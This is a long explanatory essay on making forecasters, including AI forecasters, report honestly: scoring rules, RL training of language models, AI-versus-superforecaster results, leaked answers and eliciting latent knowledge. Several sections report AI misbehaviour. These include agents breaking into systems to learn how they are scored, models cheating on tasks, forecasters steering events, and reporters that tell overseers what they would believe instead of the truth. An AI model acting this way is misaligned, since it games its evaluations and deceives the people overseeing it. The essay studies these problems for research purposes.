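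I-ELF also guarantees honesty only if contestants regard the questions as independent. When questions are linked, a contestant's chance of winning the most lotteries again depends on how her results vary together. A principal with linked questions can use ELF instead, but luck will mostly determine the winner.

Soft Max, a later design by Rafael Frongillo and colleagues, also draws the winner at random, but each person's chance of winning rises exponentially with their total score. It elicits forecasts that are nearly honest rather than fully honest. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2025) write in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that organisers rarely use any of these alternatives, partly because many people believe that ordinary contests become honest once they have enough questions.

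Monroe and colleagues prove that this belief is false. In their counterexample, one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, which is always either 0.1 or 0.9, while her rivals know nothing and report 0.5. If she reports honestly, she beats them when more than 70 percent of the events turn out the way she considers likely. If she moves all her forecasts halfway towards 0.5, to 0.3 and 0.7, she only needs more than 60 percent. She would rather win more often by a small margin than less often by a large one, however many questions there are.

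She has very little incentive to forecast cautiously, though. With 32 events, doing so raises her chance of winning from 99.92 percent to just over 99.99 percent. The principal loses much more, because it gets a forecast of 70 percent instead of 90 percent. A forecaster who valued accuracy even slightly for its own sake would still report honestly.

The paper also shows that if two forecasters both think they have a reasonable chance of winning, and neither can predict the other's entry well, their best reports are close to their beliefs. But with many strong rivals, each has to beat the best of the others, which again rewards exaggeration. Monroe and colleagues suggest showing less on the leaderboard, so that contestants don't know whether they are far ahead or far behind.

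### Checking a language model's answers against one another

A principal can also use links between questions to test a forecaster before she knows any outcomes. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) treats a model's probabilities as prices at which the model would trade in LMSR markets with b at one dollar, and calculates the largest profit that an arbitrageur could guarantee. The model fails the check if this profit is one cent or more.

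The simplest check compares a model's forecasts for an event and its opposite. Suppose a model gives a 60 percent chance that a law will pass and a 50 percent chance that it won't. An arbitrageur does best by moving the first price to 0.55 and the second to 0.45, which earns just over one cent whatever happens, so the model narrowly fails. The test is stricter near 0 and 1. Answers of 1 percent and 95 percent add up to 96 percent, only 4 points too low, but they guarantee a profit of 1.6 cents. Around 50 percent, a 4-point error would guarantee less than a fifth of a cent.

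A failed check proves that at least one answer is wrong, even if the event is decades away, but it doesn't show which one. The cause might be a misunderstood question or random variation between answers. The principal also has to know how the questions are related, which took Saguillo and colleagues considerable work even for markets on a single election.

A model can pass every consistency check and still give useless or dishonest forecasts. If it answers 50 percent to every question and its opposite, it passes the simplest check, but its answers carry no information. If it overstates the chance of a recession and adjusts its forecasts for unemployment and interest rates to match, its answers are all misleading even though they are consistent.

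## Language models trained on forecasting scores

To teach a language model to forecast, developers use events that have already happened. They give the model a question and news from before the event, ask for a probability, and reward the answer with a proper score. Consistency checks can reveal some of a model's errors before anyone knows the outcome, but they don't teach it to forecast.

### How the training works

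In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) wrote 8,041 yes-or-no questions based on news from July 2024 to January 2026. One asks whether Russia and Ukraine would sign a formal ceasefire before 1 March 2026. The model reads summaries of articles published before 3 December 2025, reasons in writing and gives a number between 0 and 1. A separate system finds the answer in later articles. The reward depends only on the number and the answer.

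Reinforcement learning trains the model by making its better-scoring responses more likely. The model answers each question eight times, and the training program compares each answer's score with the average of the eight. For a shorter example, suppose the model answers four times and the event's true probability is 0.3. The quadratic score then gives these differences from the average:

| Report | If the event happens | If it does not | On average |
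|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.205 | +0.095 | +0.005 |
| 0.3 | −0.055 | +0.045 | +0.015 |
| 0.4 | +0.075 | −0.025 | +0.005 |
| 0.5 | +0.185 | −0.115 | −0.025 |

If the event happens, the program reinforces 0.5, the worst of the four reports. The honest report scores best only on average, over many similar questions. Its average advantage is much smaller than the variation in scores from one question to the next, so developers need thousands of questions.

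The standard version of this method also divides each difference by the standard deviation of the group's scores. In the example, the scores vary more when the event happens (0.146) than when it doesn't (0.079), so the division reduces the weight of a "yes" relative to a "no". The average advantage becomes 0.42 for reporting 0.2 and 0.29 for reporting the true 0.3. The training now favours a false report, even though the score is still proper.

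*ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that with a large group of answers, the division distorts the best report unless the scores vary equally under every outcome. In the paper's experiments, the division made forecasts too extreme but hardly changed how often the model's top answer was right, so a developer who checked only that figure would have missed the problem. Both teams leave the division out.

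### Five proper scores, five forecasters

Turtel and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B separately with each of five strictly proper scores, keeping the questions, the number of training steps and the number of answers per question the same. They used the quadratic, logarithmic and spherical scores and two scores from the "beta" family. The spherical score divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(p² + (1 − p)²).

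Each beta score penalizes errors most where G, the expected score of an honest forecaster, curves most sharply. That point is near a probability of 0.125 for Beta(2,8) and at 0.5 for Beta(8,8). Under Beta(8,8), a small error at 0.5 lowers the expected score about 1,300 times as much as the same error at 0.9.

The table shows results on 965 new questions, with forecasts made 7 to 90 days ahead. Calibration error is the average gap between the forecasts and how often the events happened. Ranking is the chance that the model gives a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that did not.

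| Training score | Quadratic loss | Logarithmic score | Calibration error | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | −0.513 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Quadratic | 0.165 | −0.519 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | −0.527 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | −0.522 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | −0.554 | 0.095 | 0.737 |
| None (original model) | 0.186 | −0.559 | 0.110 | 0.725 |

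Of these events, 28.5 percent happened, so a forecaster who always answered 28.5 percent would have had a quadratic loss of 0.204. Training with the quadratic score more than doubled the model's lead over that forecaster.

All five scores have the same best report, but a model doesn't fully learn it in 200 training steps. The curvature of G determines which errors training corrects first. Beta(8,8) gives almost no reward for distinguishing a 5 percent chance from a 10 percent one, which probably explains its poor result on questions where most events did not happen. Oesterheld and colleagues had warned that very uneven stakes carry this danger.

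Models with similar losses also made different kinds of error. Turtel and colleagues separate error into bias (leaning too high or too low), lack of information, and noise (random variation between forecasts). The model trained on the quadratic score improved most by using more information, and the one trained on the logarithmic score had the least noise. A principal who can ask the same question many times and average the answers might prefer the first model, since averaging removes noise, while one who acts on a single answer might prefer the second.

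The smaller differences may be due to chance, because the researchers trained only one model per score in the main comparison. When they repeated the quadratic and logarithmic training from three random starting points, small differences in overall accuracy were not consistent, but the contrast between information and noise remained. The versions also used different amounts of computing, with one writing about seven times as much text as another.

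### Finding evidence and reporting a probability

Turtel and colleagues supplied the articles their models read, whereas Ye and colleagues' system, AlphaBet, trains an agent to find its own. The agent searches an archive of news articles published up to a given date, reads some of them, runs calculations if necessary, and gives a probability for each possible answer. It does this on several dates before each event, so 1,028 Polymarket events provided 3,965 training tasks.

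Ye and colleagues divide the agent's shortfall into two parts. The information gap is the difference between the probability that the whole archive would support and the probability that the articles the agent found support. The reporting gap is the difference between the probability those articles support and the one the agent reports. Suppose the articles support a probability of 0.7, while the full archive would support either 0.9 or 0.5, with equal chances. If the agent reports 0.6, the information gap adds 0.2² = 0.04 to its expected quadratic penalty, and the reporting gap adds 0.1² = 0.01. A proper score penalises the sum, so training can reduce either gap.

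On events from March to May 2026, training lowered the quadratic loss of the base model, GLM-4.5-Air, from 0.731 to 0.626. This loss adds up the errors over all possible answers, and guessing evenly among them scores 0.771. To see which gap had shrunk, Ye and colleagues gave the trained and untrained models each other's articles. The trained agent's articles lowered the untrained model's loss by 0.016, and the trained model's loss on those same articles was a further 0.058 lower. Most of the gain therefore came from better reporting. The articles also helped two models from other companies, so the agent had not just learned to find articles that suited itself.

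Training on several dates per event worked better than training on one, especially for forecasts more than two weeks ahead. Letting the agent keep a notebook between dates did not help. Ye and colleagues suggest this is because the training scored each date's forecast separately and never rewarded the agent for notes that improved later forecasts. Even the best version had a logarithmic score 0.40 below the crowd's.

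### How models compare with people

The best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as the best human ones. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. ForecastBench, the institute's test, uses questions that are still open. Its index gives 100 for perfect foresight and 50 for always answering 50 percent. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) lists scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI system, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for language models without special tuning.

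The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions from the AI systems, so the institute adjusts statistically for question difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are being compared with superforecasters' performance at one point in time. Good Judgment has an interest in the comparison because it sells superforecasters' work, but the institute also says that its adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

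Metaculus avoids this problem by giving professionals and AI bots the same questions at the same time. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the average score of a team of bots against a team of professionals, where zero is a tie.

| Period | Bots' score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
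| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The latest gap is far too small to distinguish from chance, though professionals still took the top four individual places. In August, AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). A year earlier, de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

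Part of this performance may come from copying market prices. ForecastBench takes some questions from prediction markets and shows entrants the market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters tested, human or AI, had reliably beaten that price. An entrant that copied it would have done better than most.

Models have done less well on the conditional forecasts that a principal needs for choosing between actions. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute found models significantly worse at these forecasts, and that experts there expect gradual improvement. The institute is now testing models on the strategy game *Freeciv*. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on, so they can observe the results of actions a player rejected, which is impossible in the real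 world.

### Which assumptions hold

When a model trains on past questions, the outcomes are already fixed, so it cannot improve its score by influencing them. The other conditions for honest forecasting also largely hold in training, but many of them fail once an agent publishes forecasts, trades or acts.

| Condition | Training on past questions | Deployed agent |
|---|---|---|
| No influence on the event | Holds | Fails if people react to its forecasts or it can act |
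| One report, at a set time | Holds if developers set the dates | Fails if it can wait or trade again |
| Payment at a fixed time | Holds, since rewards come at once | Can fail for trading profits |
| One question | Holds, since each question has its own score | Fails if it trades in linked markets |
| No stake outside the score | Holds | Fails if its owner has other interests |
| An observed outcome | Holds, apart from mistakes in the record | Depends on the question |

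AI agents already trade. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a US prediction market. Like a human trader, such an agent can delay trades, bluff or push a price. Harford also worries about who controls accurate forecasters, and quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz as saying that the only sure way to know where people will be tomorrow is to make them be there. In *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) list the feedback between published forecasts and outcomes among the field's unsolved problems.

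Developers might bring that feedback into training by using the outcomes of published forecasts to compute rewards. Subtracting the average score of a group of answers from each answer's score would limit the damage. Suppose the model gives eight answers, the developer publishes one, and the program scores all eight on the same outcome. If the published answer makes the event more predictable, all eight scores rise, and subtracting the average removes most of the gain, much as in joint scoring. This protection disappears if each answer leads to its own outcome, as when eight copies of an agent act in separate simulated worlds.

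### Four routes to steering

Hudson lists four ways in which a model could come to steer events even though nobody trained it to.

A model might search through possible forecasts, estimate what each would score and give the one with the highest estimated score. Developers could build in such a search, or the model could learn it. Forecasting systems already choose among candidates. Cassi AI's system, which leads the ForecastBench ranking, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to evaluate their reasoning before it produces a final forecast. But choosing among forecasts leads to steering only if the estimated scores include each forecast's effect on the event, and there is no evidence that any existing system's estimates do.

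Steering could also come from selection. If companies keep whichever forecaster has the best record, they may keep one whose forecasts make events more predictable, without anyone noticing why it does well. Selection does occur, since AI forecasters compete on public rankings and for customers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that it can also favour models that bet on one scenario across many questions, as contests with a single prize do. The idea that selection has ever favoured influence over events is conjecture. Many of ForecastBench's questions concern conflict statistics and share prices, which an entry in a research ranking is unlikely to affect.

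The third route is generalisation. A model trained only on past events might learn either to report what the evidence supports or to give whatever answer will score best. Both habits earn the same rewards in training because forecasts cannot affect past events. They lead to different forecasts only when people read what the model predicts. In the example where a forecast of p makes the probability of a bank run 0.3 + 0.5p, a model that reports what the evidence supports might report 0.6, while one that gives the best-scoring answer would report 1.

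This route has some indirect support. In August 2026 METR, an independent evaluator, reported that AI agents had broken into another company's systems during a test, apparently to learn how the test was scored. In December the security company Gray Swan reported that some models cheat on tasks in fewer than 1 percent of runs and others in more than 60 percent. These findings show that agents sometimes act on the process that scores them, but not that any forecaster has changed an event to fit its forecast.

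Hudson's last route, which is entirely hypothetical, is that developers might someday create powerful models by some process other than gradually adjusting them towards better scores. Hudson's toy experiments rewarded steering directly, so they don't test any of the four routes.

### When an agent stops searching

An agent that could choose the date of its forecast would score best by waiting until the answer was nearly certain. Ye and colleagues prevent this by setting the date themselves, but their agent still decides how long to search before it answers. Xu and colleagues count stopping as one of a forecasting agent's actions, alongside searching and using tools.

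If searches don't reduce its score, an agent that maximises its score should keep searching until it reaches the limit set by its developers. If the developers deduct points for each search, the scoring rule determines when the agent should stop. Under the quadratic score, a search that will move a belief of 0.5 to either 0.4 or 0.6, with equal probability, raises the expected score by 0.01. A search that will move a belief of 0.02 to either 0.01 or 0.03, also with equal probability, raises it by only 0.0001. If each search deducts 0.001, the agent would make the first search and skip the second, even if the event is a disaster and the principal would gladly pay for the better estimate. Under the logarithmic score, the second search raises the expected score by about 0.003, so the agent would make it.

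Real agents may stop for reasons unrelated to this calculation. Ye and colleagues compared AlphaBet with OpenForecaster, a method that trains a model on articles retrieved for it. After OpenForecaster training, the model made 8.3 searches and other tool calls per forecast, down from 12.4 before. Its forecasts also became less accurate on one of the two test sets. The training had rewarded good use of the articles provided but never rewarded looking for more.

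### Leaked answers

Events can take months to resolve, so developers usually also test forecasters on past events, a method called backtesting. The model is supposed to have only the information available on the forecast date. If later information leaks in, the test measures how well the model finds or recalls the answer.

The choice of question can itself reveal the answer. Paleka and colleagues give the example of asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a forecaster who knew that the test was taking place in 2025 and that the question already had an answer could deduce that the answer was "no". They found that at least 3.8 percent of the questions in one dataset, and at least 10 percent in another, revealed their answers in this way. Hoga and Lehmann left out questions with later deadlines for a similar reason. Test designers can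 avoid the problem by using only questions for which every possible answer could be known by the time of the test.

Search engines leak more information from after the date limit. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) checked Google's date filter on 393 questions. For 71 percent of them, at least one page contained important information from after the limit, and for 41 percent a page directly revealed the answer. Some pages leaked because publishers had updated them or added links to newer stories. DuckDuckGo's filter did worse. A model's quadratic loss was 0.10 with pages that leaked heavily and 0.24 with leak-free pages, barely better than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50 percent.

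*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) adds three defences to the date filter: a language model that discards suspicious results, date limits on the agent's other tools, and a block on websites that publish the answers. A frozen archive like AlphaBet's is safer, because nobody can update its pages. Even there, a search program trained on later text may rank articles higher if their topics became important afterwards. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a limit of December 2018, a year before the Covid outbreak, and the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology.

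Answers can also leak from the model's own memory. Developers state a knowledge cutoff for each model, but Paleka and colleagues warn that only its release date is a reliable limit. Ye and colleagues trained and tested on events from after their base model's release. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) proposes measuring the leakage by comparing a model's errors on questions that resolved before and after its training ended, adjusting for difficulty using, for example, the crowd's forecasts. *AI forecasting in 2026*, an overview of the field, casts doubt on earlier claims of parity with superforecasters because they relied on backtests. ForecastBench and the Metaculus contests use questions that are still open when the forecasts are made, so leaked answers cannot explain their recent results.

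Leaks do more harm in training than in testing because the reward trains the agent to look for leaked answers. One training question can also reveal the answer to another. For example, a model that has learned who won an election can infer who won the primaries. Training on the questions in date order prevents this, but the model has then always been trained on what happened just before each event, so training covers only short-range forecasts.

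Even without leaks, a model learns to predict the recorded answer, which may be wrong. Paleka and colleagues cite error rates of 1 to 5 percent when an AI search tool determines the outcomes. If 5 percent of the answers are wrong at random, the best report for an event with a probability of 0.99 is

0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.941.

Training on wrongly recorded outcomes would teach a model to understate its confidence about near-certain events. Developers can reduce these errors by checking the record more carefully, if someone can observe what happened.

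## Eliciting a model's knowledge when the answer is never observed

A scoring rule compares a report with an outcome, so it cannot reward honesty about something that nobody observes. For example, an AI system that runs a factory might contain the information that a safety sensor has failed, while its operators see only normal readings. Researchers call such information latent knowledge. Developers can train a model on questions they can check and hope it answers the others as honestly, or they can look for a substitute for the missing outcome.

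### The diamond and the two reporters

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the system carries out the sequence whose predicted video looks best to people. Many sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond while the camera shows a false picture of it. The predicted video would look perfect, but to produce it, the predictor would have to represent the tampering somehow. The developers would therefore like to ask the predictor what is happening.

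They therefore add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on simple scenes in which people are sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human terms. The human simulator answers with its prediction of what a person watching the video would believe.

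| Scene | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No |
| A thief takes it and the camera shows a false picture | No | Yes |

The training data contain only scenes like the first two, so both reporters get a perfect score. If the people who label the scenes sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it copies those mistakes. More cameras would make tampering harder, but the system would search for ways around each new one.

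The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward reporters that respond to what is really happening. The reporter is rewarded for giving different answers about two scenes that look identical on camera, where the diamond is safe in one and missing in the other. A human simulator, which answers as a person watching the camera would, has to give the same answer for both. However, a reporter could still earn the reward with answers that are different but wrong.

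### Honesty in a causal diagram

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states the problem mathematically, using causal influence diagrams. Circles in these diagrams stand for facts about the world, squares for decisions and diamonds for rewards. Arrows show what affects what, and an arrow into a decision shows what the decision-maker can see.

In the main example, a model answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Sunshine affects all three measurements, but no instrument records it. The measurements are observable when the model answers because arrows lead from them to its decision. Sunshine is latent, although the model may be able to infer it.

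A fact can be latent for one observer and observable for another. Astronomers inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and the planet remained latent until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. In training, the developers are the observers who matter, because the reward can depend only on what they can observe. The diagram therefore has no arrow from sunshine to the reward.

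An answer is truthful if it gives the fact's actual value. It is honest if it gives the value that the model itself considers most probable, so that for every other value y′

Pr(Y = y | what the model observes) ≥ Pr(Y = y′ | what the model observes),

where the probabilities come from the model's own picture of the world. A football referee who relies on a linesman's mistaken offside call is honest but not truthful. So is a referee who ignores a correct call because he wrongly believes that someone has bribed the linesman.

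Under this definition, the model reports a single value, whereas the scoring rules discussed so far elicit a probability. Friedl and colleagues chose this definition because language models usually make plain assertions. A drawback is that a model that puts the chance of a theft at 40 percent counts as honest when it answers that the diamond is safe.

### When correct feedback rewards honesty

Suppose a judge who always knows the truth gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model's expected reward for an answer equals the probability it assigns to that answer, so it maximizes its expected reward by reporting the answer it considers most likely. The judge doesn't need to know what the model believes. A referee has the same incentive if an infallible video review checks every call, even if his beliefs are wrong.

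Random mistakes by the judge don't necessarily remove this incentive. If the judge gives the wrong verdict on a yes-or-no question 10 percent of the time, regardless of the answer, a model that assigns "no" a probability of 0.6 has an expected reward of 0.58 for saying "no" and 0.42 for "yes". Predictable mistakes are more harmful. If the judge always believes the camera, a model that knows about the tampering is rewarded only for saying that the diamond is safe.

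Friedl and colleagues also prove that a model's honest answers are exactly the truthful ones if its observations are enough to settle the question and it performs almost optimally however the environment changes. An earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, two of Friedl's co-authors, shows that such a model must have learned a nearly correct causal picture of its environment. The proof also assumes that the model's answer affects nothing except its own reward. This assumption resembles McCarthy's condition that the forecaster cannot influence the event, and it could fail in the vault, where answers help determine the next action.

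### The impossibility result

The paper's negative results concern an "evaluation simulator", a model that reports what its judge would conclude, such as the human simulator. If the judge makes mistakes during training that the model can learn to predict, every model that earns the highest possible reward is an evaluation simulator.

The main theorem covers a judge who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. Friedl and colleagues compare two goals, telling the truth and matching the judge's verdict. In training, the same answers are best for both, so a model with either goal earns the maximum. Outside training, the goals require different answers when the judge is wrong. If the training method does not favor one model over another when both do equally well in training, it may therefore produce the evaluation simulator, which matches the judge's verdict. For example, a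 model trained on an engineer's correct verdicts about simple programs might learn to spot faults in general, or only those the engineer would notice.

The result depends heavily on indifference, which in the paper means that, for all the developers know, the method could produce either model. The theorem doesn't establish how likely the method is to produce the evaluation simulator. Real training methods favour some solutions over others, and if honest translation were simpler for a network to learn than simulating a judge, training might reliably find it. The paper's abstract rules out every method that uses only feedback on behaviour, but the proof does not cover a method known to favour honest translation in this way. Developers could also try to distinguish the two models by examining their internal workings.

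The paper also assumes that the model and its developers divide the world into the same variables. If nothing in the model's representation corresponds to "the diamond", it is unclear what an honest answer would be.

Friedl and colleagues point out another difference between training and scoring rules. An auction or a scoring rule takes people's goals as given and rewards them for each report, whereas training is meant to shape a model so that it stays honest even when it isn't rewarded. A substitute for the outcome can provide a better reward during training, but it cannot guarantee what the model will do afterwards.

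### Scoring reports against other reports

Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, scores an agent's report against another agent's report instead of the outcome. Suppose the diamond is missing half the time, and Alice and Bob each inspect the vault and are right 80 percent of the time, with independent errors. If Alice concludes that the diamond is missing, Bob has a 68 percent chance of concluding the same. The principal treats a report of "missing" from Alice as a 68 percent forecast that Bob will say "missing", and a report of "safe" as a 32 percent forecast. If Bob is honest, Alice expects a quadratic score of −0.218 if she is honest too and −0.347 if she lies.

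Honest reporting is an equilibrium, but so is always saying "missing" without looking. The second equilibrium gives each agent −0.102, which is more than honest reporting gives, even though its reports are worthless.

Later designs pay for information instead of agreement. Alice receives

log Pr(Bob's report | Alice's report) − log Pr(Bob's report).

If both are honest, she expects 0.066, the mutual information between their reports. If both always say "missing" and the principal's probabilities reflect this, her report doesn't help predict Bob's, so she earns nothing. But a principal who still assumed they were honest would pay each of them 0.307.

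Paying for information doesn't prevent relabelling, in which everyone says "safe" for "missing" and "missing" for "safe", because the relabelled reports predict each other just as well as honest ones. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) proves that no mechanism of a broad class can always pay more for the truth than for a relabelled version. The paper's Disagreement Mechanism rewards individuals for agreeing with others but rewards the group for disagreement. Honest reporting then earns as much as any relabelling and more than any other equilibrium in which everyone follows the same strategy. Kong and Schoenebeck consider relabelling unlikely because it requires such close coordination.

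### Peer prediction with language models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses peer prediction to train language models. A separate model, the "expert", estimates the probability of one participant's answer, first without and then with a second participant's answer. The second participant's score is the increase in the log probability of the first participant's answer. Scoring doesn't require the right answer, so the expert can be much weaker than the participants.

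In the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues used four clones of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as participants and built 120,000 pairs of better and worse answers from the scores. Training on these pairs restored most of the truthfulness the model had lost when it was earlier trained to deceive, even when the expert had only 135 million parameters. In separate tests, language models that judged answers directly did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold.

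The basic theorem assumes that all the models share a prior. A second theorem allows different priors if there are enough participants and experts. Suppose one answer can change the probability of another by a factor of at most 2.7, and the models' priors differ by no more than the same factor. For a question with four possible answers, the formula gives about 1,500 participants and 1,500 experts as the number needed to ensure, with 95 percent confidence, that a model gains less than 0.1 by lying. The models' priors must also be independent draws from a population, so a thousand copies of one model would count as a single draw.

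Copies cause a more basic problem. If two copies see the same data and always give the same answer, an expert that understands their reports rewards them according to how much the answer varies, whether or not it is true. If the diamond is missing 1 percent of the time, copies that honestly report whether it is missing get an average reward of 0.056, while copies that report whether the date is odd or even get 0.693. Copies that all report what a human would believe also predict one another perfectly, and no copy can gain by being the only one to switch to the truth. People may need extreme coordination to relabel their answers, but copies can share a convention without communicating.

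Comparing a report with something independent of the reporter's information doesn't work either. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a paper on using language models in economic theory, describes a proposed scheme for eliciting honest grades that did this, and graders could do at least as well by always giving the same grade. Peer prediction therefore needs reporters whose information is related through the truth but who don't make the same mistakes.

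Qiu and colleagues could measure truthfulness because their questions had known answers. If every clone had held the same false belief, the scores would not have revealed it.

### Markets that settle on their last report

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, use a later and better-informed report in place of the outcome. Traders report one at a time, and after each report the market closes with a fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last. If the last forecast is r, a trader who replaced forecast q′ with q receives

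Σ rᵢ log(qᵢ / q′ᵢ).

This is the LMSR payment averaged over outcomes, as if r were the true probability. The last k traders receive a flat fee instead. If everyone repeats the current forecast, nobody earns anything from the score.

The flat fee ensures that the last trader knows much more than anyone whose payment depends on the last forecast. Suppose the market opens at 0.5 and Alice's evidence supports a probability of 0.6, but she claims it supports 0.9. If only one trader follows her, with a signal that is right 80 percent of the time, that trader believes her and makes a higher forecast as a result. Alice then expects to earn 0.257, compared with 0.020 from honesty. With three later signals, she still expects to earn slightly more by lying. With four, she expects to lose 0.052 by lying, because the later evidence outweighs her claim.

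Hiding Alice's report from the last trader would not solve the problem. If Alice believed 0.8 and the last trader had only one signal that is right 80 percent of the time, she would expect a final forecast of 0.608 and would do best to report that instead of 0.8.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if k is large enough, the traders share a prior, every signal is at least slightly informative, and the signals are independent given the truth. Chen and colleagues found that traders in an ordinary market report immediately under the same independence condition.

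In *Carroll Mechanisms*, a research plan for markets that reward people for revealing their reasoning, Brown and McCormick (2026) doubt that real traders share a prior. They consider two groups with different priors. One group might treat an official denial as evidence against a rumour, and the other as evidence for it. If the last trader comes from the first group, the market pays everyone according to that group's interpretation, so members of the second group have reason to predict that interpretation instead of reporting their own beliefs. Brown and McCormick also warn that an anonymous market can set aside the last k trades but can't ensure that k different people made them. If one person made them all, they would not contain k independent pieces of evidence.

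Copies of one model break the independence assumption in the same way. Suppose a model misreads the evidence 20 percent of the time and all its copies make the same mistake. After five copies have reported "missing", the right probability is still 0.8. If each copy treats the others as independent, the market reaches 0.999 and pays the earlier copies as though they had been nearly certain to be right. Copies that accounted for their shared errors would stop at 0.8, but the market would still have only one piece of evidence, however many copies took part.

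The principal could have a trusted person report last. This works if that person can combine the earlier reports with good evidence of their own. But in the vault example, the person sees only the video. If they rely on it, a model rewarded for matching the last forecast does best by predicting what a human would believe, which is what the human simulator does.

### Keeping advisers away from their own answer key

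A reporter might also influence any substitute for the outcome. A language model that reads an adviser's report, makes a decision and then judges the report may be persuaded by the same text at every stage. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) proposes "settlement factorization", which separates the decision from the payment. The principal may use everyone's advice to decide, but once the decision is fixed, an adviser's own report must not affect the label, the verdict that determines that adviser's payment. The label can come from hidden tests, later audits or other advisers' reports.

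In practice, the adviser's report may still have some influence on the verdicts. Let ε be the largest difference in the probability of any set of verdicts between the actual procedure and a reference procedure that ignores the report. If payments vary by at most L, honesty's advantage over lying shrinks by at most 2Lε. Suppose payments run from 0 to 100 dollars and honesty would earn at least 10 dollars more than any lie under the reference procedure. Then ε must be below 5 percent to guarantee that honesty still earns more. If the adviser could also gain 4 dollars by changing the decision, ε must be below 3 percent.

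Della Penna proves that the factor of 2 cannot be lowered. Half of the loss comes from reports that sway the judge, and the other half from advisers who know the judge's existing bias and write to suit it. Larger payments can outweigh an adviser's interest in the decision, but they don't deter advisers from influencing the judge, because the reward for manipulation grows just as fast. Random audits, which use the reference procedure in an unpredictable selection of cases, can help. If ε is 8 percent and the adviser has no interest in the decision, auditing more than 37.5 percent of cases is enough to protect the 10-dollar advantage.

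The separation matters more as the number of advisers grows. In one example from the paper, a decision depends on two hidden facts. Several advisers check each fact, and each adviser is right 80 percent of the time. If their payments depend only on the joint decision and whether it was right, one false report matters only when the others are evenly split. The alternative is to pay each adviser 1 for agreeing with the majority of the others who checked the same fact. The table shows how much more an adviser expects to earn by being honest than by lying when payments vary by at most 1.

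| Advisers per fact | Paid on the joint decision (at most) | Paid on the others' majority |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| 11 | 0.026 | 0.58 |
| 21 | 0.002 | 0.60 |

The majority rule is a form of peer prediction, so it also fails with copies. No copy's report affects its own label, so ε is zero. But if all the copies misread the evidence in the same way, the majority is wrong, and a copy that noticed the mistake would lose money by reporting it. Della Penna warns that separate prompts to one model can share biases, and that leaving out an adviser's own report achieves little if the same owner controls several of the others. The paper also cites evidence that language models favour their own writing when judging.

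Settlement factorization therefore only protects a label that is already good. If the reference procedure is a human's verdict on the video, even a perfectly separated payment rewards the human simulator.

### Describing the judge to the model

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) train a model on feedback they accept is flawed, and describe the flaws in each training prompt, rather than trying to build a reward that makes honesty optimal. When they use the model, they describe a better judge than any in training and rely on the model to generalise. They draw some encouragement from earlier research in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels corrected some, but not all, of the weaker model's errors.

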